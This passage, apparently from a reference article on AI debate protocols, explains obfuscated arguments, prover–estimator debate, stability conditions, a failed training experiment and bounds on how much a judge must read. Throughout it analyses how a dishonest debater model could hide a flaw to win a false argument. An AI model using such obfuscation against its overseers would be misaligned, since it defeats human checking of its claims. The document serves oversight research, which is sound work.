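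But this brings back obfuscated arguments, because Alice can fill her first transcript with claims for which the second oracle returns "I don't know". If one of them is false, Bob has to expand all 10,000 steps to be sure of finding it, which removes the saving.

The researchers considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. If she claims to know whether a large number has factors in a certain range, Bob can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can expose a false answer. They call this a trapdoor question. The test works only if Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows and Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

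This isn't always possible. For example, in one puzzle the solver must find an input for which a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse, produces a prescribed output. Bob can't easily make up such a puzzle with a known solution, because he would first have to solve it. If the output can be any random-looking string, he can choose the input first and compute the output from it.

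A reader of the essay raised a simpler objection, that the fresh copy of Alice could just say "I don't know". One of the researchers replied that this would count against her only if the test question was about as hard as the original, and that they did not know how to formalise such a comparison usefully. By then they had found a different protocol with better properties.

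## Prover–estimator debate, 2025–2026

Obfuscated arguments work because Bob has to say where the flaw is. In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in June 2025, Bob (the estimator) only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice (the prover) then has to show that he is wrong. The first preprint had an error in its main theorem, and the team published a corrected version in July 2026.

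### The game

Before the game, the parties agree on an aggregator, a depth d and a number ρ that limits how sensitive Alice's arguments may be. The corrected game then goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw comes up yes with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.
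2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob says how likely each combination of answers to the sub-claims is. This also gives a probability for each sub-claim on its own.
4. A program draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and applies the aggregator. On average, the result is the probability that his new estimates imply for the current claim. If this differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
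5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with rewards ρ times as large.
6. After d splits, a person judges the one claim that is left. If Alice named the right direction, she gains the difference between Bob's probability and the person's answer, which counts as 1 or 0. Otherwise she loses it.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Bob says there is a 90% chance that a program is free of a certain bug, and Alice says this is too high. She splits the claim into claims about separate functions. If Bob's estimates for the functions imply only 60%, he has contradicted himself by 30 percentage points in the direction she named, and she is rewarded for it. To keep his estimates consistent with 90%, he has to be too optimistic about at least one function, and Alice can continue the debate there.

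If the person in step 6 needs to see evidence, a copy of Alice that knows nothing about the debate supplies it. This form of cross-examination prevents Alice from tailoring the evidence to the claim in dispute.

### One false sub-claim among nine

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with nine sub-claims, all of which must hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick one to challenge, and would pick a true one eight times out of nine.

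Now he can say that exactly one of the nine is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He gives each sub-claim an 8/9 chance of being true and the conclusion no chance at all, which is consistent. (This is why he has to give probabilities for combinations. Nine independent chances of 8/9 would imply a 35% chance that the conclusion is true.)

Alice has to pick a sub-claim and say in which direction Bob is wrong about it. If she says "too low", she gains 1/9 when the sub-claim is true and loses 8/9 when it is false. On average she gets:

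(8/9 × 1/9) − (1/9 × 8/9) = 0

Alice also gets zero if she says "too high". If she splits the chosen sub-claim in the same way, Bob spreads his doubt over the new pieces, and after six splits he gives each leaf a 1 in 531,441 chance of being false. She doesn't get the reward in step 1 either, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right, so she gets nothing for her argument even though nobody has found the flaw.

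The same applies to RSA-2048. If Alice claims it is prime, Bob can spread his doubt over her ranges of possible factors. She could gain only if she knew better than Bob where the factors are.

### Where Bob's probabilities come from

Equal probabilities are right only if Alice has no clue where the flaw is. For example, if she knows that errors tend to occur in functions without tests, she can gain an advantage over Bob unless he takes this into account. He needs probabilities that she can't improve on, whatever she knows.

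The proof uses an idea that Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, developed for predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Each patient either survives or doesn't, so nobody can check such a probability directly. Instead, they imagine a medical board that receives patients' files. Each file contains either the patient's real outcome or an outcome drawn at random using the predicted probability. The predictions are good enough if the board can't tell which kind it has received. Formally, for every test in an agreed set:

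|P(test accepts a real outcome) − P(test accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive, the other half are certain to die, and no feasible test can tell them apart. A prediction of 50% for everyone then passes, even though it is wrong about every patient.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for the board. It may see only the files, see the predictions too, ask for predictions about other patients, or inspect the program's code. The tests in the debate proof correspond to the second level, since they use the claims, Bob's probabilities for them, and the answers. Passing at this level is roughly equivalent to being well calibrated in every group the tests can pick out. For instance, if Bob gives a 70% chance to each of a group of claims about untested functions, about 70% of them should be true.

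The size of the predictor at this level depends on ε and the complexity of the tests, but not on the complexity of the truth. Bob can therefore match Alice even if he can't solve the problems she uses to obscure her argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a suitable Bob for a fixed Alice using online gradient descent, a method that corrects an estimate in small steps:

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
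2. Look for a test, built from Alice's own moves, that can distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth by more than a small amount δ.
3. If there is one, change the probabilities slightly to reduce the test's advantage.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

A standard theorem limits how long this can take. Over T steps, the estimates do worse than the truth by an average of at most a constant divided by √T per step. But they do worse by more than δ on every step where a test succeeds, so the process must end within a number of steps proportional to 1/δ².

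Nobody could carry out this procedure, because step 2 requires the true answers to the sub-claims. The proof shows only that a reasonably small Bob exists, so training has to find him in some other way. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, asked whether such an existence proof might be too weak to matter in practice.

### Stability

Bob can also misuse his freedom to express doubt. Even if all nine sub-claims are true this time, he can say that exactly one is false and that the conclusion is therefore false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 1/9 on each sub-claim, so an honest Alice can point only to small errors in his sub-claim estimates.

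The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that small errors cannot overturn. A split is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε between 0 and 1. Take any probabilities for the combinations of answers under which each sub-claim, considered on its own, has a chance of at most ε of getting the wrong answer. Then:

P(the aggregator gives the wrong result) ≤ ρ × ε

If ρ is 3 and no sub-claim is off by more than 10 percentage points, the conclusion is off by at most 30 percentage points. The table gives the smallest possible ρ for some splits into nine sub-claims. It also gives the payoff an honest Alice is guaranteed if every split in a tree of depth 6 has that ρ.

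| Aggregator | Sub-claims that are true | Fewest errors that change the result | ρ | Honest payoff, 1/ρ^7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 9 | 1 of 9 | 9 | 1/4,782,969 |
| Majority | 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 | 1/78,125 |
| Majority | 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 | 1/2,187 |
| Majority | 9 | 5 of 9 | 1.8 | about 1/61 |

ρ depends on both the aggregator and how clear the majority is. It equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. This equality later made it possible to prove how many judgements such debates need.

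The definition in the first preprint was wrong. It should have limited Bob's error on each sub-claim by itself (the marginal probability), but it limited his error on each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones (the conditional probability). The difference matters if Bob says that sub-claims tend to be false together. Suppose nine sub-claims are all true and the majority decides the conclusion. Bob gives an 18% chance that five of them, chosen at random, are false, and an 82% chance that all are true. He is off by only 10 percentage points on each sub-claim but by 18 points on the conclusion. The old definition excluded these estimates, because once some sub-claims turn out false, he gives the others a much higher chance of being false too. If his conditional estimates had to stay within 10 points of the truth, the conclusion would be off by less than 0.1 points, so an argument could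 look far more stable than it was.

### Why honesty pays

With the corrected definition, there are two guarantees. For completeness, Alice must be able to answer the question and all the sub-claims correctly, and her splits must be ρ-stable. Her average payoff is then at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

however much computing power Bob has. If each condition fails on at most a share γ of the questions, the guarantee holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.

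For soundness, there is a Bob for every Alice, honest or not, who keeps her average payoff below

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller margin requires a larger circuit for Bob. His circuit has size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question in bits, and each gate can query Alice.

In the tree of width 9 and depth 6 with ρ = 3, six of the nine sub-claims agree with the result at every split. If both debaters are honest, Alice gets the reward of 1/3^7 = 1/2,187 from step 1 and nothing from later steps.

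Now suppose Alice correctly answers yes, and Bob says the chance of yes is zero. This lets him avoid a loss of 1/2,187. To stay consistent after the first split, he must be off by at least 1/3 on some sub-claim, and Alice continues with that one. He must be off by at least 1/9 on some sub-claim after the second split, and by at least 1/729 after the sixth. He then loses 1/729 when the person judges that sub-claim, three times the loss he avoided. He could admit the truth earlier, but if he did so after the first split, he would contradict himself by 1/3 in a round where the rewards have a weight of 1/243, and would again lose 1/729. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round to offset how quickly the error in a false estimate can shrink.

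A developer can therefore reward Alice according to her payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that she will answer nearly all questions correctly if training reaches the equilibrium they describe. If stability and Alice's ability to answer each fail on at most 1% of questions, and the other margins are 1% of the honest payoff, she answers fewer than 5% of questions incorrectly.

Stability is needed only for completeness. Without it, Bob may be able to beat true arguments, and Alice has no reliable incentive to answer correctly. But false answers still earn her almost nothing on average, so her payoff stays low and the developer can see that training has not worked. This is why the researchers say stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

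### A signal of one part in 2,187

Each debate needs only one human judgement, but a payoff of 1/2,187 may be hard to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the number of debates needed for a useful training signal to be roughly the inverse of the payoff difference between honesty and dishonesty. That would be about 2,200 debates here. If Bob picked sub-claims at random in a tree with one false leaf, he would catch the error on average once in 531,441 debates.

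This count ignores noise. The following estimate is this reference's own calculation and does not come from the paper. The last judgement can change Alice's payoff by as much as 1 in either direction, depending on Bob's probability for the leaf. If σ is the standard deviation of her payoff per game, an average of 1/2,187 stands two standard errors above zero after

N = (2σ × 2,187)²

games. If Bob typically gives the last claim a 50% chance and Alice disputes this, σ is about 0.5 and N is about 4.8 million. If he gives it a 1 in 729 chance of being false, and this is accurate, σ is about 0.037 and N is about 26,000. If he is always certain and right, there is no noise and the payoff is visible at once.

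So in a noisy case, measuring the payoff would take about nine times as many human judgements as there are leaves in the tree. But the games can be about different questions, whereas checking every leaf settles only one, and a reward model could supply most of the judgements. A clearer majority would also greatly reduce the number of games needed, to about 3,700 in the noisy case if all nine sub-claims were true at every split.

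### The cost of a wide split

Bob's size grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims because in the proof he lists a probability for every combination of answers. With nine sub-claims, there are 512 combinations and the factor 2^(3q) is about 134 million. In the example, η must be smaller than 1/2,187 to distinguish honesty from dishonesty. Ignoring constant factors and the length of the question, the formula gives a circuit with about 2 × 10^17 gates. Checking all 531,441 leaves would take far less computation.

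A deeper tree would not change this, because each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by 9 and 1/η² by ρ², which is also 9. The bound grows more slowly than the tree only if ρ² is smaller than q. With 27 sub-claims of which 18 are true, a majority vote has ρ = 3.6, so ρ² is about 13, which is below q = 27, but 2^(3q) is then about 2.4 × 10^24.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, so the exponential factor in their analysis does not grow with the size of the problem. They mention another algorithm that needs computation proportional to 2^q instead of its square, but this is multiplied by roughly the number of weights in the debater's neural network. These amounts of computation are upper bounds, so a language model might estimate the probabilities well with much less, just as an experienced reviewer can often say which parts of a program probably contain bugs without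 finding any. Nobody has proved how large Bob needs to be if ρ stays fixed, and the researchers list this as an open problem.

### Guarantees that hold on average

If Bob gives two claims a 50% chance each and only one is true, he is right on average but wrong by 50 points about both. Alice may, by luck, challenge him in the right direction and win with a false argument, so the result of a single debate is only weak evidence about who was right. Soundness limits Alice's average payoff over many questions, and we can tell from the equilibrium result how often her answers are wrong, but not which ones.

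The theorem also depends on the order in which the debaters choose their strategies. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to the strategy that does best given that the follower will choose the best response to it. Alice has to be the leader because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. If she could change her strategy after his was fixed, she might find a kind of claim on which his probabilities were wrong.

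To approximate this in training, the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates against a Bob who has adapted to her. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of equilibrium is harder to train for than one in which each debater has a best strategy whatever the other does. Their protocol, from October 2026, guarantees the stronger kind of equilibrium for every individual question.

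Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. In the proof he can consult her, and in practice the two would be copies of the same model or very similar models. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that if Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might make arguments Bob could not defend against. Chen and colleagues' objection that debate needs two equally able models therefore applies more strongly to prover–estimator debate than to doubly-efficient debate.

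### True but delicate arguments

Barnes pointed out in the same discussion that a stability requirement excludes proofs and other arguments in which every step must hold. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples. It also didn't make her much less worried about obfuscation, because a judge could already stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated.

She was commenting on the first preprint, which did not allow errors to grow from one level to the next. The corrected version allows them to grow by a factor of ρ, so it formally covers proofs too. But for nine steps that must all hold, ρ is 9 and the honest payoff at depth 6 is about one in 4.8 million, too small to be much use for training.

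One reply is that people should distrust such arguments anyway if the individual judgements are uncertain. Researchers who combine the results of many studies usually check whether leaving out any one study changes the conclusion. Li and colleagues make a similar point about a claim that 50 of 99 papers support, where a mistake about one paper would reverse the majority. This reply is persuasive for literature reviews but less so for software, where a single wrong character can make a program fail.

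There may also be no way to check such arguments with less effort. The spot checks that Chen and colleagues propose don't work on them, and a second model can't help because it can't find the error in an obfuscated argument.

Alice can sometimes make a delicate argument stable by collecting more evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this works if each human judgement the argument needs can be replaced by a majority vote over the answers to enough other questions, each of which independently indicates the right judgement. If each answer is right two-thirds of the time, the majority of about 45 independent answers is right 99% of the time. But if all 45 rely on the same flawed dataset, they may be no better than one. The vote would still look stable, and the debate could reward a false conclusion. This method is therefore safe only if the answers are independent. The protocol can't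 check that by asking more questions of the same kind, so somebody has to understand where the evidence comes from.

We don't know how many true answers have stable arguments. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a correct but different proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

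### Training language models on the protocol

A 2025 sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use, relies on training a model through debate with guarantees of this kind. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models on prover–estimator debate. In June 2026, a month before the correction to the theory, the paper appeared in the proceedings of a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

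The researchers used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters, and they also tried versions with three and eight billion. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided the final claims by majority vote over several checks.

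The 1B models trained for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. Training updated Bob after each round to reduce his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the judge's answer of 0 or 1. Reinforcement learning updated Alice after every fifth round. Her reward depended on finding claims where Bob's probabilities were wrong and on reaching correct final answers.

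Neither model learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60% and his Brier score kept fluctuating. Alice's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. Her KL divergence from her starting point hardly changed, so she was still playing much as she had before training. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3B model, Alice's first sub-claim did not represent the original claim, her next one had little to do with the first, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though he could read the passage.

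Guan and Hou compare these results with what the theory assumes:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are well calibrated | They did not improve consistently |
| Alice's splits are stable | Sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| The debaters respond well to each other's strategies | Alice's behaviour barely changed |
| The final judgements are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

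The experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion that the failures are structural and not just a result of using small models. Alice received an update only every fifth round, at most 20 in 100 rounds, so it isn't surprising that she changed little. The 8B model needed four days for 120 rounds. Results from a 1B model that can't split a claim sensibly are also weak evidence about models that can.

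The training also differed from the protocol. Bob learned to match the judge's answers instead of minimising Alice's payoff, so the debaters were not playing the zero-sum game that the theorems describe. Guan and Hou also kept the trees shallow and did not construct any obfuscated arguments, so the experiment could not show whether the protocol resists them.

It does show that debaters won't necessarily learn the intended strategies just because the rules reward them. Without sensible sub-claims, Bob has nothing meaningful to estimate, and without good estimates from Bob, Alice's rewards are mostly noise. Guan and Hou therefore suggest making the final judgements reliable first, then selecting coherent sub-claims and training Bob on them separately. They would train Alice and Bob together only after that, and leave tests with deliberately hidden flaws until the training is stable.

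## How much of a debate the judge must read, 2026

Even when a debate ends with a single human judgement, the judge first has to read enough of it to know what is in dispute. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that reading a few dozen bits is enough for a very large class of problems. This result assumes perfect debaters and gives little indication of how long a person would need.

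### Counting bits

The question is a function f that takes an input of n bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. For example, f might return 1 if a list of a million bits contains an odd number of ones. Alice argues that the answer is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1. They take turns writing one bit at a time, for a number of rounds agreed in advance.

The judge then reads single bits from the input or the transcript. The judge can choose each bit based on the ones already read, but must decide after at most ℓ bits. The debater who is right must be able to win whatever the other one writes. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which such a debate exists.

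Debate query complexity counts the bits the judge reads. It does not limit the debaters' computation or the length of the transcript, unlike the bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved for doubly-efficient debate. It also does not count questions put to a person, because there is no human oracle and the judge is a fixed rule that determines which bit to read next and when to stop.

### One gate in a trillion

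Suppose a circuit computes f. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and the last gate gives the answer. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate. He can choose a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the last gate if Alice has written a 1 there.
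3. The judge reads which gate Bob has named, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate is wrong, or if it is the last gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the answer is 0, Alice can write down the true values, and Bob has nothing to point to. If the answer is 1, she must either admit it at the last gate or write a wrong value somewhere, and Bob can point to that. The judge reads log₂(size) bits to identify the gate and three bits to check it:

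DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3

For a circuit with 10¹² gates, 40 bits are enough to give every gate its own number, so the judge reads at most 43 bits. Reading all of Alice's values at one per second would take about 31,700 years. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to what the judge must read.

Doubly-efficient debate uses the same idea. The 2026 paper calls it cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy of a debater.

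### Working back from the answer

This method is wasteful for small circuits. For example, the function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) has three gates, so the judge would read two bits to identify one of them and three to check it, when reading the four input bits would be quicker.

Alice and Bob can do better by starting at the last gate and working backwards. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so the answer is 1. Bob has to say which AND gate outputs 1, and he names the one on the left. Alice says it outputs 0, so she has to name an input to it that is 0. She names x₁. The judge reads three bits, their two choices and then x₁, and decides for Bob because x₁ is 1.

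In general, Bob chooses at every OR gate and Alice at every AND gate. Each choice takes one bit, and the judge reads one input at the end. This gives a second upper bound, where the depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the answer:

DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1

The proof is for circuits of AND and OR gates. Other gates, such as exclusive-or (which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1), must first be rebuilt from these, which makes the circuit deeper.

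Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this game from Karchmer and Wigderson, who used it to relate a circuit's depth to how much two people must communicate. The game suits shallow circuits, but pointing to a gate leaves the judge less to read when the circuit is deep. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read 1,001 bits in the game and only 23 if a gate were named instead.

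### The least a judge can read

A judge can't do much better than this. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place. The second can be in one of two places, depending on the first bit's value, and the third can be in one of four. A judge who reads ℓ bits therefore has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 different places to look.

If some input bit is not among these places, changing it can never change the verdict. So if f depends on all n input bits, all of them must be among these places, and DQC(f) is greater than log₂ n. For the function with four inputs, a judge who reads only two bits has just three places to read from, so the debate that used three bits was the best possible.

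For a list of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits. A circuit of 999,999 exclusive-or gates can compute whether the list contains an odd number of ones. The judge can read 20 bits to identify a gate and three more to check it, so the minimum for this function is between 20 and 23 bits.

### Which problems need so little reading

The main theorem is that the problems for which the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with advice. For each input length, the algorithm receives one extra string of polynomial length. This string can be arbitrarily hard to compute but must be the same for all inputs of that length.

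Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that O(log n) bits are enough for these problems by starting from the 2018 proof, which gives each PSPACE problem a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge. That judge may have to read the whole debate, but its reasoning is a computation, so Alice can write it out gate by gate after the debate. Bob then points to one gate, and a new judge checks only that gate. If the old judge's reasoning takes n^c gates, for some constant c, the new judge reads at most c × log₂ n + 3 bits. Repeating this with the new judge would not reduce the number of bits further, because checking a gate would again add bits to read.

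The converse holds because a judge who reads a × log₂ n bits has fewer than n^a places where they might look. The debaters can skip any round the judge never looks at by imagining a reply, so a debate of polynomial length is enough. The advice is a table of polynomial size that lists where the judge looks next and what the judge decides.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. This is too strong, because the constant c depends on the problem. The bound is 43 bits if the original judge's reasoning takes n² gates, and 63 bits if it takes n³. With n¹⁰ gates, far more than anyone could build, the bound is still only 203 bits.

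### Judges who choose at random

Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that letting the judge pick bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time hardly reduces how much it must read. If f depends on all n of its input bits, the judge still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, which is 17 when n is a million.

For each position in the input, some pair of inputs differs only at that position and has different answers. One transcript can fit both inputs if Alice writes what she would honestly write if the first were the real one, and Bob writes what he would honestly write if the second were. The judge can then tell the two inputs apart only by reading the bit where they differ.

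A judge who follows a fixed rule and reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can look at fewer than n/8 places. In at least seven-eighths of the pairs, the judge gives both inputs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. The error rate is at least 7/16, or about 44%, and choosing at random between several such rules can't bring the average error below this.

They also show how to replace a randomised judge who reads q bits with a deterministic one who reads fewer than q + log₂(L) + 10 bits, where L is the combined length of the input and transcript. If L is a trillion, the deterministic judge reads fewer than 50 extra bits.

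These results apply to judges who sample from a debate that already works with a deterministic judge. The lower bound comes entirely from the need to reach every bit of the input, and it does not set a minimum on how much of the transcript a randomised judge must read.

### The link to circuit size

Because a small circuit guarantees a debate with little reading, a proof that some function needs a lot of reading would also prove that it has no small circuit. If a function needed at least log₂ n + 6 bits, the size bound would give

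log₂ n + 6 ≤ log₂(size) + 3

and every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates.

Proving that a specific function needs large circuits is notoriously difficult. Comparing the number of functions with the number of small circuits shows that most functions need circuits of exponential size. But in April 2026, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) noted that nobody had proved that any specific function in NP needs even 10n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best proven lower bound at about 5n gates and said that proving a debate lower bound of log₂ n + 6 would be a breakthrough.

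The figure of 5n was already debatable, because it holds only for circuits without exclusive-or gates. The size bound allows any gate with two inputs, since the judge only has to look up the gate's correct output. The best lower bound for such circuits was 3.1n until recently. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) cites a newer bound by Mishra and Santhanam of just under 4n for a function in P.

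Since late November 2026, none of these records has stood. A paper on matrix multiplication that OpenAI posted on 24 November contains a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. The bound was for a kind of network that can imitate circuits. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits Weis with using it to show that a certain problem in P needs at least on the order of

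n × (log₂ n)^η

gates, for some fixed η greater than 0. This eventually exceeds 5n, 8n and every other fixed multiple of n. On 5 December the proof-checking site Go Check Yourself published a Lean proof that carries the bound for element distinctness over to ordinary circuits, described in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). The proof gives no value for η, so we can't tell how long a list has to be before the bound passes 8n.

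The argument that links debates to circuits is still correct, but a debate bound of log₂ n + 6 would no longer imply a record circuit bound. The debate bound would now have to exceed log₂ n by an amount that grows with n.

The new circuit bound doesn't imply that judges must read more, because the inequality works in only one direction. For example, the input could be a list of 2²⁰ numbers (about a million), each 40 bits long. Bob says that two of them are equal and names them, which takes 20 bits each. Alice names a position, out of the 40, where she says they differ, which takes six bits. The judge reads both numbers' bits at that position and, if they match, decides for Bob. The judge reads 48 bits in total, 46 from the debaters and two from the input of 42 million bits.

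### What a bit costs a person

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the human effort a debate requires grows with log n, not with the difficulty of the problem. This is true of the number of bits the judge reads, but not necessarily of the time the judge spends. The last step in a circuit is a single AND or OR, but in a debate about a research paper it might be deciding whether a study's control group was suitable, and a person could spend hours on the data before giving a one-bit answer.

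In the argument tree of width 9 and depth 6, Bob can name a leaf with 20 bits, and one more bit tells the judge what Alice said about it. Neither the input nor the transcript shows whether she was right, so the person still has to work that out. If Alice also wrote the leaf's text during the debate, the judge has to read that too. Fifty words of plain text take up about 2,400 bits, more than a hundred times as many as Bob needs to name the leaf. The judge's work then depends much more on the length and difficulty of a single claim than on the number of claims.

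The theorem would cover human judgement if somebody could describe that judgement as a circuit, because Alice could then write out its gates like any others. Nobody can do this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debates with human oracles as an open problem. They also leave open the case where the judge is a large language model whose workings the debaters can't use.

This model also doesn't count the debaters' computation. That is a reasonable simplification for the circuit with a trillion gates, since Alice and Bob only have to run the circuit, which computers can do quickly. The result for PSPACE/poly requires far more computation, because the debaters must play a whole debate perfectly, which can take exponential time, before Alice writes out the judge's reasoning.

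Assuming that the debaters are all-powerful removes the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob always finds the flaw. A real Bob might have to guess which gate is wrong, and if he named a correct one, Alice would win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether the judge can still read only a logarithmic amount of the debate when the debaters are bounded, and whether debates between real language models come close to needing so little reading. Li and colleagues proved bounds on the number of human judgements needed with bounded debaters that October.

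## Sensitive arguments and the lower bound on judgements, October 2026

A debater with unlimited computing power can lead the judge to a false leaf. A bounded Bob may not know where it is, but he doesn't need to in the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026. He picks sub-claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of Alice's argument. This catches false claims reasonably often, unless a few mistakes about sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. The same paper proves that no protocol can work with far fewer questions to the human oracle, at least if asking is the only way to find out what people would say.

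### How few mistakes would change the conclusion

The probabilities come from fractional block sensitivity, the quantity that equals ρ in prover–estimator debate. Suppose Alice splits a claim into q sub-claims and answers each of them. A set of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing all her answers in that set would change the conclusion. Give every sensitive set B a weight w_B of at least 0, so that the sets containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight that this rule allows:

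ρ = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B over the sets containing i ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i

Suppose a claim has nine sub-claims. If all nine must hold and Alice says that they do, each sub-claim is a sensitive set by itself and can have a weight of 1, so ρ is 9. Under majority vote with six in favour, Alice would have to be wrong about two of the six to reverse the result. The six can be split into three separate pairs, each with a weight of 1, so ρ is 3. With five in favour, a mistake about any one of them reverses the result, so ρ is 5.

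This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimum. The dual gives a weight t_i of at least 0 to each sub-claim instead of each set. The weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1, and the total should be as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ t_i, where Σ t_i over the members of B ≥ 1 for every sensitive set B

With six of the nine sub-claims in favour, each of the six gets a weight of 1/2 and the other three get 0, so the weights again add up to 3. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, so each of the six has a one-in-six chance. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least two of the six are false, and Bob picks a false one at least a third of the time.

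A majority vote treats all supporting sub-claims alike, but other aggregators don't. Suppose a drug counts as effective if the trials tested the right compound and at least four of eight trials were sound. Alice says all nine sub-claims are true. One mistake about the compound would overturn her conclusion, as would five mistakes about the trials. The dual gives the compound a weight of 1 and each trial 1/5, for a total of 2.6. Bob therefore asks about the compound 38% of the time and about each trial 8% of the time. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 38% chance of picking a false sub-claim, whichever kind of mistake Alice has made. If he chose all nine equally often, he would find a mistake about the compound only 11% of the time.

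The calculation can become difficult when a claim is split into many sub-claims. The dual has one constraint for each sensitive set, and q sub-claims can have up to 2^q − 1 such sets, which is 511 for nine sub-claims and about 6 × 10^29 for 99. For a majority vote, symmetry gives the answer without a list of the sets, but the calculation may be impractical for an aggregator with no such structure.

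### The protocol

Li and colleagues call their protocol FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity. The parties first agree on an aggregator, a depth d and a limit ρ on how sensitive any split may be. One run then goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if the aggregator, applied to these answers, contradicts her answer to the claim.
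3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random using the dual weights, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that sub-claim.
5. After d splits, a person judges the one claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's, and otherwise Bob wins.

A dishonest Bob might falsely object in step 3. But if a split really is too sensitive, he can prove it by listing at most q sensitive sets with their weights, and a program can check the list by running the aggregator.

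If Alice is honest and keeps her splits within the limit, she always wins, because she is right about every sub-claim Bob could pick. In the tree of width 9 and depth 6, she answers 54 sub-claims per run instead of writing out all 597,871 claims.

Now suppose that her first answer is false. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she answers wrongly in step 2. B can't be empty, because the aggregator would then have produced the right conclusion, and hers is wrong. Reversing her answers in B would make all her answers right and so change the conclusion. B is therefore sensitive, and its dual weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a member of B with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend a false answer again, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits, she has either lost already or given a false answer about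 a leaf, where the person contradicts her, with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d)

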